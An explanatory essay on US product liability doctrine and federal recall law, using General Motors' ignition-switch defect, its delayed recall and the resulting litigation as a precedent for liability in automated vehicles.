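# Liability for defects in automated vehicles: the GM ignition-switch recalls as a precedent

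## How product liability law treats known and unknown defects

Product liability is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. In the United States it is mostly state law, and *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (Wu, 2015) notes that it varies from state to state. Much of it developed in response to car crashes. One of the most prominent recent cases began in 2014, when General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of GM's engineers had known about the fault for a decade. Companies now sell cars that software steers and brakes, and they run driverless taxis. When one of these vehicles crashes, the injured person's lawyer will rely on the same doctrines, but the manufacturer may be able to argue, as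 GM could not, that nobody knew or could have known about the fault.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and two of them matter for liability today. A driver assistance (Level 2) system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human must keep watching the road. A driverless (Level 4) system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, with no human expected to intervene, but only on the roads and in the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. The maker can nearly always blame a driver after a Level 2 crash, but there may have been no human driver in a Level 4 crash.

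Whether the GM case is a precedent for automated vehicles depends on whether "precedent" means a binding ruling or an influential example. A binding precedent is a ruling on a point of law that lower courts in the same system must follow. When a state's supreme court settles how juries should judge a car's design, every trial judge in that state must follow the ruling, but judges in other states need not. An influential example is a verdict, settlement or piece of reasoning that later judges, lawyers and companies copy because it persuaded or frightened them. Jury verdicts and settlements can only be influential examples, however large the sum. Even a binding ruling may apply more narrowly than its language suggests. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court repeated an older line that "it is only the decision on the facts that is binding precedent".

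Judges take many product liability rules from the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not law until a state adopts it. In 2012, for example, the federal district court in New Hampshire ordered briefs on whether the state would recognise one of the duties in the Third Restatement.

### Negligence and strict liability

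Negligence is failure to take reasonable care. In a negligence case, the jury considers what the manufacturer knew, what it should have found out, and what a careful company would have done about it. For a long time, most customers could not recover damages even from a careless manufacturer. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English case that American courts followed, a mail-coach driver thrown from a broken coach lost because he had no contract with the firm that had promised to maintain it. New York's highest court abandoned the contract requirement in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), after a wooden wheel collapsed and threw a Buick's owner out of his car. Injured people could now sue the manufacturer, but they still had to prove carelessness in its factory, largely from records it held.

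*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces strict liability for defective products to Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, he argued that responsibility should fall wherever it will best reduce the danger, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. His court adopted this view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and the American Law Institute put it into section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1965.

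Strict liability is liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. Under section 402A, a seller is liable for physical harm caused by a product in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if the seller took all possible care. Wu lists four things the injured person must show, none of which concerns what the seller knew: that the defendant sold the product and is in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, that it reached the user without substantial change, and that the defect caused the injury.

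### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A's single rule works well for one bad bottle in a batch but badly for a product that is dangerous even when built as designed, because there is no sound example to compare it with. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in its 1998 volume on products liability, replaced that rule with separate standards for three kinds of defect. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law-school text, courts have widely adopted the three categories but disagree over the test for design defects.

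Section 2, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces, makes knowledge relevant through the word "foreseeable", which appears in its definitions of design and warning defects but not of manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, "even though all possible care was exercised". A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. The test for a warning defect is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

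| Type of defect | Known to the maker at sale | Knowable with reasonable care | Unknowable at sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Design | Liable if a reasonable alternative design would have cut the risk | Same as for a known defect | Usually not liable; a minority of states apply tests that leave room for liability |
| Warning | Liable if a reasonable warning would have cut the risk | Same as for a known defect | Usually not liable, though a duty to warn may begin once the maker learns of the danger |

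Knowledge alone does not make a design defective, since every car maker knows that its cars can kill people. But a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it did not know about it. Steenson (1998) gives the Restatement's reasons for this rule in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*. Manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control, so they know that a predictable number of flawed units will get through, even if they cannot say which. Many of those flaws come from carelessness that a customer could never prove. And if manufacturers pay for the injuries, the price of the product will include that cost.

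When a company copies the same driving software into every car, few copies will depart from the design. Most claims about the software will therefore concern design or warnings, where it matters whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the risk.

### Risk-utility and consumer expectations

Most courts judge a design by the risk-utility test: a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have cut the risk by more than it cost. The drafters of the Third Restatement, Clune notes, openly linked it to a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Hand treated a failure to take a precaution as negligent when

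$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a better part would cost $10 per car and would prevent a crash that costs $5 million and befalls one car in 100,000. Then $P \times L$ is $50 per car, and leaving the part out is unreasonable. If the crash befalls one car in a million, $P \times L$ falls to $5 and the cheaper design is defensible. (Where the alternative would only reduce the risk, $P$ is the reduction.)

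The answer depends on which estimate of $P$ is used. Suppose the engineers tested carefully and honestly put the chance at one in a million, but ten years of crashes then showed that it had always been one in 100,000. The design passes if it is judged on what the maker could have known at the time of sale, but fails if it is judged on what is known at trial.

Courts rarely apply this calculation directly. Many work from seven factors that the law professor John Wade proposed in 1973 and the New Jersey Supreme Court listed in *Feldman*. They include the product's usefulness, the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the availability of a safer substitute, and the maker's ability to remove the danger without making the product useless or too expensive. Two others are whether the user could avoid the danger by taking care and whether the user would be aware of it. The maker of a Level 2 system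 will rely on those two because its design assumes an attentive driver, but a Level 4 maker can hardly use them against its own passenger.

The older alternative to risk-utility analysis is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. In the test's classic form, the maker's knowledge doesn't matter, so the maker may still be liable for a defect that nobody could have found. By Clune's count, only seven states keep that form, while sixteen jurisdictions require both risk-utility analysis and proof of a reasonable alternative design. Five others let the injured person use either test. Since *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), California has reserved the consumer expectations test for cases that lay jurors can decide without expert help, and Clune lists three states that follow California. The list includes Florida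 because of a 2020 decision by an intermediate appeals court. But Florida's supreme court declined to adopt the risk-utility standard in 2015, and the appeals court cannot overrule it, so Florida law is less settled than Clune's list implies.

Critics call the consumer expectations test vague and say that ordinary people have no expectations about complicated machinery. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo* (2017), a rollover case, Ford argued that buyers have no view on the strength-to-weight ratio of a car roof. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected the argument. It allowed expert evidence on the risk, and thought that jurors could weigh this alongside the instructions, warnings and advertising to decide whether the roof protected people less well than a reasonable buyer would expect. The court's reasoning seems to apply at least as well to software. Few people can say how a car's perception system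 ought to classify an object, but most would expect the car not to drive into a pedestrian in plain view. Advertising can raise that expectation, and a clear warning can lower it.

### Foresight or hindsight

Courts have disagreed most about the last column of the table. The state-of-the-art defence, which European law calls the development-risk defence, is that the risk could not have been discovered when the product was sold. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers with asbestos diseases, and the families of workers who had died, sued over products sold without warnings. Some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s. The makers argued that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos dangerous only to people in textile mills, who breathed far more of the dust. The court assumed this was true but still struck out the defence.

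The court gave three reasons for holding makers liable for dangers that nobody suspected. First, makers can insure against the loss and include the cost in their prices. Nobody can price an unsuspected danger, but the court still preferred to spread the loss across everyone who makes and buys products rather than leave it with the people who got sick. Second, what an industry knows depends partly on how much it spends on safety research, so making companies pay for undiscovered hazards gives them a reason to look for them. Third, a trial over what scientists could have discovered in a given year would need experts in the history of technology and would confuse the jury. The research argument applies best to automated driving, where what a company can know about its system depends heavily on how many miles it tests and simulates and how closely it reads the logs.

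Two years later, in *Feldman*, the same court largely retreated from *Beshada*. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and it left her with gray teeth. Lederle, the maker, said that the side effect was unknown when it wrote the drug's literature. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that makers must warn of dangers they know of or should know of, given the information available when they distribute the product. A warning about an unknowable danger, the court wrote, "warns one of nothing". The court did not overrule *Beshada* but limited it to its own circumstances, and it applies to almost no other cases.

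*Feldman* gave makers only part of what they wanted. The court held them to the knowledge of an expert in the field, who keeps up with research and pays attention to complaints from doctors and customers. It also required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available. Finally, the court considered what the maker knew at different times. Lederle had proposed a warning to the Food and Drug Administration in November 1962, yet kept selling Declomycin without one through most of 1963. The justices wrote that a verdict based on Lederle's ignorance during that period would be a miscarriage of justice, and they ordered a new trial.

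Most states now follow the foresight rule. New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), a short history, reports that people thought *Beshada* went too far. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court let the maker show that the risk was "neither known nor knowable" when it sold the product. Massachusetts, which had sided with *Beshada*, switched to the foresight rule in 1998. So in most states a design or warning case about an obscure fault becomes a dispute over when the maker should have known about it. A company that records every drive its cars make will find it hard to claim for long that it didn't know about a fault.

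### Proving the defect, the cause and the shares of blame

A crash can destroy the evidence of its cause, and faulty software may leave no broken part to find. The malfunction doctrine, in section 3 of the Third Restatement, lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the fault. The event must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must not point to something else, such as bad maintenance or driver error, as the sole cause. The doctrine suits crashes like the one in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), which Wu describes. Mrs Henningsen was driving a new car when she felt something crack; the steering wheel spun, and the car left the road and hit a sign and a brick wall. The inference weakens as a car ages and passes through repair shops. It also does not show what the maker knew, so it can support a claim for compensation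 but does little to show that a company deserves punishment.

The defect must also have caused the injury, though not necessarily the crash. If an airbag fails to open in a collision that was the driver's own fault, the maker is liable for the additional harm. Under section 16 of the Third Restatement, it is liable for all of the harm if nobody can separate the extra injuries from those the driver would have suffered anyway.

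Under the comparative fault rules used in most states, the jury divides responsibility by percentage and the judge reduces the award to match, so a driver with $10 million in damages who bears 40% of the blame collects $6 million. Many states give nothing to a claimant whose share exceeds about half, and a few still bar negligence claims by anyone who was at all careless. These rules matter greatly for Level 2 cars, because the maker usually argues that the driver was not watching.

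### Punitive damages

The difference between a defect the manufacturer knew about and one it only could have discovered matters most for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish conduct. Carelessness is not normally enough to win them. The injured person usually has to prove malice or conscious disregard of a danger, which in practice means finding internal documents.

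The Ford Pinto is the standard example. Richard Grimshaw, aged 13, was severely burned when another car rear-ended the Pinto he was riding in and its fuel tank ruptured. Wu recounts that jurors learned that Ford knew of the weakness, that an $11 part could have prevented the accident, and that the company had calculated that the part would cost more in total than the lives it would save were worth. They awarded just over $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were later cut to $3.5 million.

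Courts have never really resolved the conflict between Hand's formula and jurors' reactions to its use. Ford had done something close to the calculation the formula calls for, and the jury was furious that it had put a price on life. A company looks reckless if it skips the calculation, but a written record of it becomes the plaintiff's best evidence. Wu sensibly advises design teams to imagine defending each decision in court, but this does not remove the dilemma.

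### Duties after the sale

A post-sale duty is a maker's duty to warn about, or repair, dangers discovered after sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, as summarised by the law firm Reed Smith (1998), the duty to warn arises when the maker knows of a substantial risk and can identify the people to warn, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. The duty applies whether or not anyone knew of the risk at the time of sale. A maker can therefore have no liability for a design whose defect was unknowable at sale, but still face a claim years later because it discovered the defect and did not warn people.

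Companies dislike the post-sale duty to warn because it never expires. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, reports that the professors who drafted the Third Restatement called it a "monster duty". The usual objection, according to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), is that makers struggle to trace customers when a product often changes hands. That objection had some force for an old car on its third owner, but it has much less for a car that connects to its maker's servers every day and can show a message on its screen.

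Bexis (2024), a blogger on the defence side of drug and device litigation, endorses section 11's narrow rule that a maker is liable for failing to recall a product only when it disobeys a government recall order or carries out a voluntary recall negligently. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*, an insurer's guide, explains that a maker that gives a prompt post-sale warning is still liable for having sold a defective product.

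### Federal recall law

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States and can order them. Federal law defines a defect loosely, to include any defect in performance, construction, components or materials, and requires a recall when the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 dispute over GM truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in ordinary use is enough to establish a defect, and that the government need not identify the engineering cause. This ruling is helpful when software fails for reasons its programmers cannot identify.

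Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker must tell the regulator and the cars' owners once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it relates to safety. NHTSA's recall regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), give it five working days from that decision. The deadline dates from at least 1971, when Carter's *FMVSR Interpretation* answered a truck maker that wanted fifteen. The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* lets the maker choose between repairing the car for free, replacing it and refunding the price less an allowance. A software fault can be repaired with an over-the-air update, a software change sent to vehicles remotely.

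The weak point of the five-day deadline is that it runs from a decision inside the company. A company whose committees never quite decided could claim that the five days had not begun. In 1983, in another GM case, a federal trial court partly closed this gap by holding that the duty also arises when a manufacturer should have decided.

NHTSA can order a recall, but the process is slow. The agency must let the manufacturer respond before it makes a final decision, and the manufacturer can then contest that decision in court, where the agency has to prove an unreasonable risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014) reported about a hundred defect investigations a year and found that manufacturers initiated virtually all recalls.

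Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 to give NHTSA earlier warning of defects. The agency's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put the act into effect. Manufacturers must file quarterly reports of deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints. But NHTSA also needs time to review the data it receives. Government auditors, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated in 2002 that NHTSA staff screening complaints from the public had about twelve minutes for each one.

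A recall does not by itself prove that the maker owes anyone damages. It covers cars that might have the defect, and NHTSA regulations require the maker to estimate what percentage actually do. In the last of its three ignition-switch recalls in early 2014, GM recalled 823,788 cars because it could not tell which ones had received about 95,000 faulty switches, so at most about one in nine was affected. An injured person still has to prove that her own car was defective and that the defect hurt her. Judges disagree about whether jurors should hear about the recall, since the rules of evidence generally bar the use of later safety improvements as proof of fault. Complying with federal safety standards does not shield a maker from a state-law suit.

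NHTSA regulations require the recall file to contain a chronology of the principal events behind the manufacturer's recall decision, including the warranty claims and field reports and when each arrived. A lawyer trying to show that a defect was known or knowable often starts with this chronology.

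## The GM ignition switch: what failed and what the company knew

The chronology General Motors (2014) gave Congress begins with an October 2004 report that the key could turn while the car was moving. GM closed the report without action, using a code that meant the part met requirements, although the engineer in charge of the switch had known since 2002 that it did not meet them.

### How the key slipped

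The key turns the ignition switch through four positions: Off, Accessory, Run and Crank, which starts the engine. In GM's small cars of the early 2000s, a spring held the key in Run by pressing a small pin, the detent plunger, into a notch in a plate. Turning the key out of Run meant forcing the pin out of the notch, so a short pin or a weak spring made the key easy to turn.

Engineers measure this resistance as torque, here in newton-centimetres (N-cm). One N-cm is the twist from a force of one newton, about the weight of a small apple, applied one centimetre from the centre. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate the recall. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), which follows his findings closely, gives GM's target as 20 N-cm, plus or minus 5, so any switch below 15 failed the specification. Some accounts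 give the requirement as 20 and others as 15, but they describe the same rule.

McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch*, an exhibit from a House hearing, gives a torque of 9.24 N-cm for a switch from a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt and 17.57 N-cm for a new replacement. Each figure comes from one switch, but they are consistent with tests by the supplier, Delphi. It told Congress that most of the original switches it tested measured below 10 N-cm, according to Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*.

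GM calculated that about two pounds of keys would turn a 10 N-cm switch by weight alone, while a switch at the 15 N-cm minimum would need about three. A fob and three keys weigh only a fifth of a pound. But GM had recorded a jolt of 13.1 times gravity when a Cadillac hit a test pothole at 25 mph, and under that jolt the same keys would pull with 2.66 pounds of force, enough to turn the 10 N-cm switch but just short of the 2.70 pounds needed at the 15 N-cm minimum. The comparison is rough, because a jolt lasts an instant and the Cadillac was a different car. The driver's knee could also turn the key, which sat low on the steering column. A slot in the key's head let the key ring slide to one end, where it had more leverage.

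When the key moved out of the Run position, the engine stopped and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes. The airbag module also lost power, so the front airbags could not deploy if the car then crashed.

The switch could therefore cause a crash by stalling the car, or make a crash worse by disabling the airbags after the car had left the road. GM's data mostly concern the airbags. By October 2013 the company had 23 reports of airbags failing to open in 2005–2007 Cobalts and the similar Pontiac G5. All the cars had left the road, and GM's engineers suspected that a bump or the driver's knee had turned the key before the main impact. Crash recorders showed the key in Accessory or Off in 14 of the 23 cases and in Run in eight, so the switch probably did not cause every failure.

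### Approval below specification

GM wanted a switch that was cheaper and less likely to fail or catch fire than its older ones, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). It also wanted to give its small cars a European feel, according to the Toledo Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014). Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the part, settled the torque specification in March 2001, although the supplier had already warned that the switch was falling short.

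GM admitted these events in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly came back "Not OK". In February 2002 a Delphi engineer reported torque readings as low as 9.5 N-cm and warned that a fix might crack other parts of the switch, wear out the detent and harm its electrical performance. DeGiorgio replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to "maintain present course". GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion that year and, on his recommendation, also used it in the Cobalt.

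The supplier may already have designed a better part. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that the supplier had designed a long plunger as well as a short one in 2001. In a design-defect case, the long plunger would be the obvious candidate for a reasonable alternative design.

The low readings also make it harder to say whether the switch had a manufacturing defect or a design defect. Because GM's written specification required at least 15 N-cm, an injured driver could argue that nearly every early switch had a manufacturing defect, which would make GM liable regardless of what it knew. GM could reply that the weak switch was the design because DeGiorgio had approved it. The same dispute could arise over driving software that ships despite failing its maker's written requirements.

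### Stalling as an inconvenience

Customers complained almost as soon as the Ion went on sale, and GM employees driving early cars stalled them too. In January 2004 a GM engineer called the weak switch a "basic design flaw" that needed correcting "if we want repeat sales". Beasley Allen's *Complaint* (2014) quotes the remark. The firm filed the lawsuit for the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2005 Cobalt in March 2010.

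Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told senators that GM's engineers were fully aware that cars were stalling while moving but considered this a matter of convenience, not safety. In May 2004, GM staff staged a demonstration for NHTSA to show that a driver could safely handle a rolling stall. NHTSA accepted that stalls were not always safety defects but would not promise to exempt them from recalls.

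In October 2004 Gary Altman, the Cobalt's program engineering manager, bumped the key with his knee on a test drive and the engine died. The next month GM opened the first of six inquiries into changing the switch or key on new cars. Engineers considered moving the lock higher up the steering column, which they called a "sure solution", and strengthening the switch. They also considered replacing the slot in the key's head with a round hole, at about 57 cents a part. One engineer asked DeGiorgio whether the switch met its torque specification. DeGiorgio started two replies and sent neither, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

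GM closed the inquiry in March 2005. Its engineers had decided that every option would take too long, cost too much and leave some chance of the key turning, so none was "an acceptable business case". But the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager thought that losing power steering and power brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it regardless of cost, though he had not considered the airbags. In a second inquiry that spring, GM chose the round-hole key but then dropped the change. It adopted that key for the 2010 model year.

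In June 2005 two GM safety executives found that a knee could easily switch off a Cobalt. GM then told the press that this happened "in rare cases" and advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. It also told a newspaper that it did not consider the problem a safety issue. A columnist at the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* found it funny to hear someone "pretend that turning off the engine by mistake isn't a safety issue".

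GM had already sent dealers a notice in February 2005. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) states that this notice named the low torque as the cause and mentioned a possible "stall". Late that year GM replaced it with a service bulletin that offered complaining customers a small insert to turn the slot in the key into a hole. A senior manager had kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid NHTSA's attention, although he knew that customers would use it. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers ever received an insert.

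In March 2010, nine days before Brooke Melton's crash, GM recalled Cobalts for a power steering fault unrelated to the ignition switch and acknowledged that losing power steering was itself a safety defect. The ignition switch defect disabled both the power steering and the engine.

### The redesign under an old part number

DeGiorgio authorised a stronger switch in April 2006, with a longer plunger and a new spring. He left the part number unchanged, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the old switch from the new one without taking one apart. Why he did this remains unexplained. GM later could not determine when the new part reached the assembly line, though its engineers thought it was around November 2006.

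The unchanged part number confused GM's investigators for years. They could see that airbag failures were concentrated in the early Cobalts, but the records showed the same switch in every model year. When the investigator on the case asked DeGiorgio in early 2012 what had changed, DeGiorgio said nothing relevant had. Other engineers could have corrected him, because someone had recorded the stronger plunger in March 2007 in GM's notes on a different Ion problem.

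The Meltons' lawyers found the change by comparing parts. In December 2012, their expert, Mark Hood, tested the switch from Brooke Melton's car against a replacement while a GM engineer watched, and the replacement took much more force to turn. At DeGiorgio's deposition on 29 April 2013, the Meltons' lawyer showed him X-rays of an early switch and a later one with a visibly longer plunger. DeGiorgio testified that he knew of no such change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference himself.

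The new switch was still not very strong. Delphi told Congress that most of the redesigned switches it tested had a torque of 15 N-cm or less, which put many of them at or below GM's minimum.

### The link to the airbags

Some GM employees understood by 2001 that the airbag module lost power whenever the key left Run, but the engineers who handled the stall complaints in 2004 and 2005 did not make the connection. GM had set up one of the committees that reviewed the proposed repairs partly to catch such problems. Valukas explained that it included engineers who worked on different vehicle systems so that somebody would notice when a fault in one system affected another.

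The first deaths with unopened airbags came in 2004, in Saturn Ions, whose recorders stored nothing after the power failed. The Cobalt's recorder did store the key position, and it showed the key in Accessory after a crash that killed a 16-year-old driver in Maryland in July 2005. Two teenagers died in another Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. A police officer who examined that car wrote in February 2007 that the switch appeared to have been in Accessory, which had kept the airbags from opening. Indiana University researchers reached the same conclusion in April and cited GM's service bulletin.

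By spring 2007 the defect was plainly knowable, since outsiders had found it with less information than GM had. There is also a good case that it was knowable in 2005. GM knew then that the key slipped and that the car's electrical systems shut down as a result, and it could have worked out from the car's design how this affected the airbags. In GM's defence, NHTSA had agreed that stalls were not always dangerous, and a single airbag can fail to open for many reasons. But GM would have little room to plead ignorance under the *Feldman* standard, which holds a maker to the knowledge of an expert who pays attention to complaints.

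GM began tracking the airbag failures in 2007 but did little with the results. In 2011 a company lawyer, worried about the lack of progress, arranged a meeting with the investigators, who assigned someone to the problem. He had made little headway by March 2012, when GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, and they bought fishing scales to measure the force needed to turn it. Within a day a GM electrical engineer had identified the switch as a probable cause and told his boss, who told a senior investigator and a company lawyer. Measurements on 44 vehicles that May supported his conclusion. In most of those from the 2003 to 2007 model years, the force needed to turn the key was below specification.

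### Twenty months to a recall

GM did not report the defect to NHTSA until 7 February 2014, about 20 months after those measurements. Its investigators spent much of that time looking for the best remedy and for a complete explanation of why later cars were safer. They got that explanation from the Melton deposition in April 2013. GM's lawyers then hired an outside expert, and the company's own investigator paused his work until the expert reported. In June 2013, while GM waited, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec after his 2007 Cobalt ran into trees. The airbag had not deployed, and the ignition was in the accessory position.

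The expert confirmed the difference in July, and in October Delphi sent the paperwork for the 2006 change. GM put the matter into its formal recall process only after that. In November it told NHTSA that in 2012 it had taken an average of 13 days to go from that process to a decision, but the switch took almost three months. In December the executives who voted on recalls asked for more study, although GM was already ordering parts. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM scrambled to get new ignition switches 2 months before recall* described a request to Delphi for 500,000 switches at $5.17 each.

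The committee of executives voted for a recall on 31 January, and GM notified NHTSA five working days later, which met the five-day deadline if it ran from the vote. Prosecutors counted instead from spring 2012, when GM employees knew of the danger, and GM accepted that it had missed the deadline by about 20 months. The first recall covered only about 700,000 cars. GM added the Ion and other models later in February, after criticism in the press.

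### What the repair would have cost

Under the risk-utility test, the stronger switch was worth fitting if it would have prevented more harm than it cost. The cost is in an email between GM engineers, an extract of which appears in AllAboutLean's *Excerpt from GM Email on the GM Recalls* (2014). The better switch would add about 90 cents a car and need $400,000 of tooling for almost 500,000 units. Spread over that many, the tooling comes to about 80 cents, for a total of $1.70. (This is probably too high. Shine's *GM avoided redesign of defective switch in 2005 to save US$1 each* notes that carmakers spread tooling costs over several years.)

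The benefit of fixing the switch depends on what counts as harm. GM's engineers expected the fix to save 10 to 15 cents a car on warranty repairs. If a stall is only an annoyance, those savings are most of the measurable benefit, and the fix costs more than ten times its benefit.

Counting injuries reverses the answer. GM had sold 618,014 of the 2005–2007 Cobalts and G5s in the United States, and five of the 23 airbag reports involved deaths. Since the key was out of Run in 14 of the 23, suppose that the switch was responsible for three of the five fatal crashes. Suppose also that a stronger switch would have prevented half of those, and value each at an assumed $5 million. The benefit is then

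$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 \times \$5{,}000{,}000}{618{,}014} \approx \$12 \text{ a car}$$

The result barely depends on the airbags. Brooke Melton's parents blamed her death on the loss of power steering, not on the airbag. The value of one such death, spread across the same cars, is about $8 a car.

| What counts as harm | Benefit per car | Cost per car | Worth fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls, as a warranty expense | $0.10–$0.15 | $1.70 | No |
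| Stalls, with one fatal crash | about $8 | $1.70 | Yes |
| Airbag failure, with the assumptions above | about $12 | $1.70 | Yes |

GM could have justified the repair in 2005 without these figures, which rely on deaths it could not have counted then. At $5 million a life, a $1.70 repair that saves 10 cents in warranty costs pays for itself if it prevents one death in about three million cars. An engineer who knew that the airbags stopped working when the engine shut off would hardly have estimated a lower risk. GM's engineers rejected the repair because they left injuries out of the calculation.

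A better defence is that the repair would have been incomplete. GM's reports of possible key movement, relative to the number of cars and their years on the road, fell by more than half between the 2005 and 2006 Cobalts, before the new switch arrived, so something other than the switch must have contributed. Four of the airbag reports also came from cars that GM believed it had built after the change. The calculation therefore assumes that the stronger switch would have prevented only half the deaths, and the benefit is still about seven times the cost.

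GM's delay made the repair far more expensive. In late 2013 the company estimated that recalling 778,563 cars would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 each. It had also considered reprogramming the airbag module to stay active for a while after the key moved out of the Run position. But the module was not built for reprogramming, and about a quarter of the cars would have needed new modules. A maker that can send an over-the-air update has a much cheaper remedy, which makes a delay like GM's harder to justify.

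### Incompetence or concealment

Valukas interviewed more than 230 witnesses and blamed a decade of individual and organisational failures, including poor management and "byzantine committee structures". He concluded that GM had been incompetent but had not conspired to hide the defect, although he found that DeGiorgio had concealed the 2006 change. The Meltons' lawyers alleged that GM as a company had deliberately concealed the defect from the family, the regulator and the public. The difference between incompetence and deliberate concealment matters most for punitive damages.

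Neither account came from a neutral party. Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, which Insurance Journal (2014) described as GM's outside counsel, and prosecutors later addressed their agreement with GM to him and two colleagues. The Meltons had settled with GM in 2013 and were suing again, and proof of fraud would help them get around the time limit for claims.

The family's lawyers could point to the rejected repairs, the reassuring press statement and DeGiorgio's denials under oath. In June 2013 a Cobalt engineer also testified to a "business decision not to fix this problem", according to a timeline by WWNO (2014). But a business decision about stalls does not prove that anyone was hiding a risk of airbag failure, and GM's records from 2005 suggest that the engineers had not thought of that risk.

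The Center for Auto Safety called Valukas's report a whitewash because it passed over 2,004 death and injury reports that GM had filed with NHTSA on the recalled models. The group also pointed to a 1976 ruling against GM that treated an engine cutting out on the road as a safety hazard. The 2,004 reports are weak evidence because they cover every kind of death and injury claim on those cars. The ruling is stronger evidence because it gave GM good reason to doubt its view of stalling. Insurance Journal (2014) later reported that Valukas had left out the emails about the December parts order.

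GM's admissions in 2015 support parts of both accounts. They confirm Valukas's finding that the engineers of 2005 did not connect the switch with the airbags. But GM also admitted that a manager removed the word "stall" from the bulletin to avoid the regulator's attention, and that staff kept the problem outside the normal recall process after they understood it in 2012. Incompetence fairly describes the early years, but not the bulletin or the last 20 months.

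At a House hearing in June 2014, the chairman, Tim Murphy, complained that Valukas had not settled whether GM's lawyers had knowingly withheld evidence in injury suits (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). In the Melton case, a court ordered GM in February 2013 to hand over its documents on the design and testing of the switch. According to the family's lawyers, GM said it had produced everything, but the documents included nothing about the 2006 change to the switch.

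## The GM injury claims and the criminal case

People hurt by the ignition switch could sue GM or apply to a compensation fund that the company paid for. The regulator and federal prosecutors pursued GM for keeping quiet about the defect. GM paid almost $600 million through the fund and more than $900 million to the federal government, but it does not seem to have lost a jury verdict over the switch.

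### The Melton settlements

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old pediatric nurse, died near Atlanta in March 2010 when her Cobalt skidded into another vehicle. Her parents sued GM in a Georgia state court, and their lawyers exposed the redesign of the switch. The family settled for $5 million in September 2013, according to White's *GM settles high-profile ignition-switch case with Georgia family*. That was about five months after DeGiorgio's deposition and five months before the recall.

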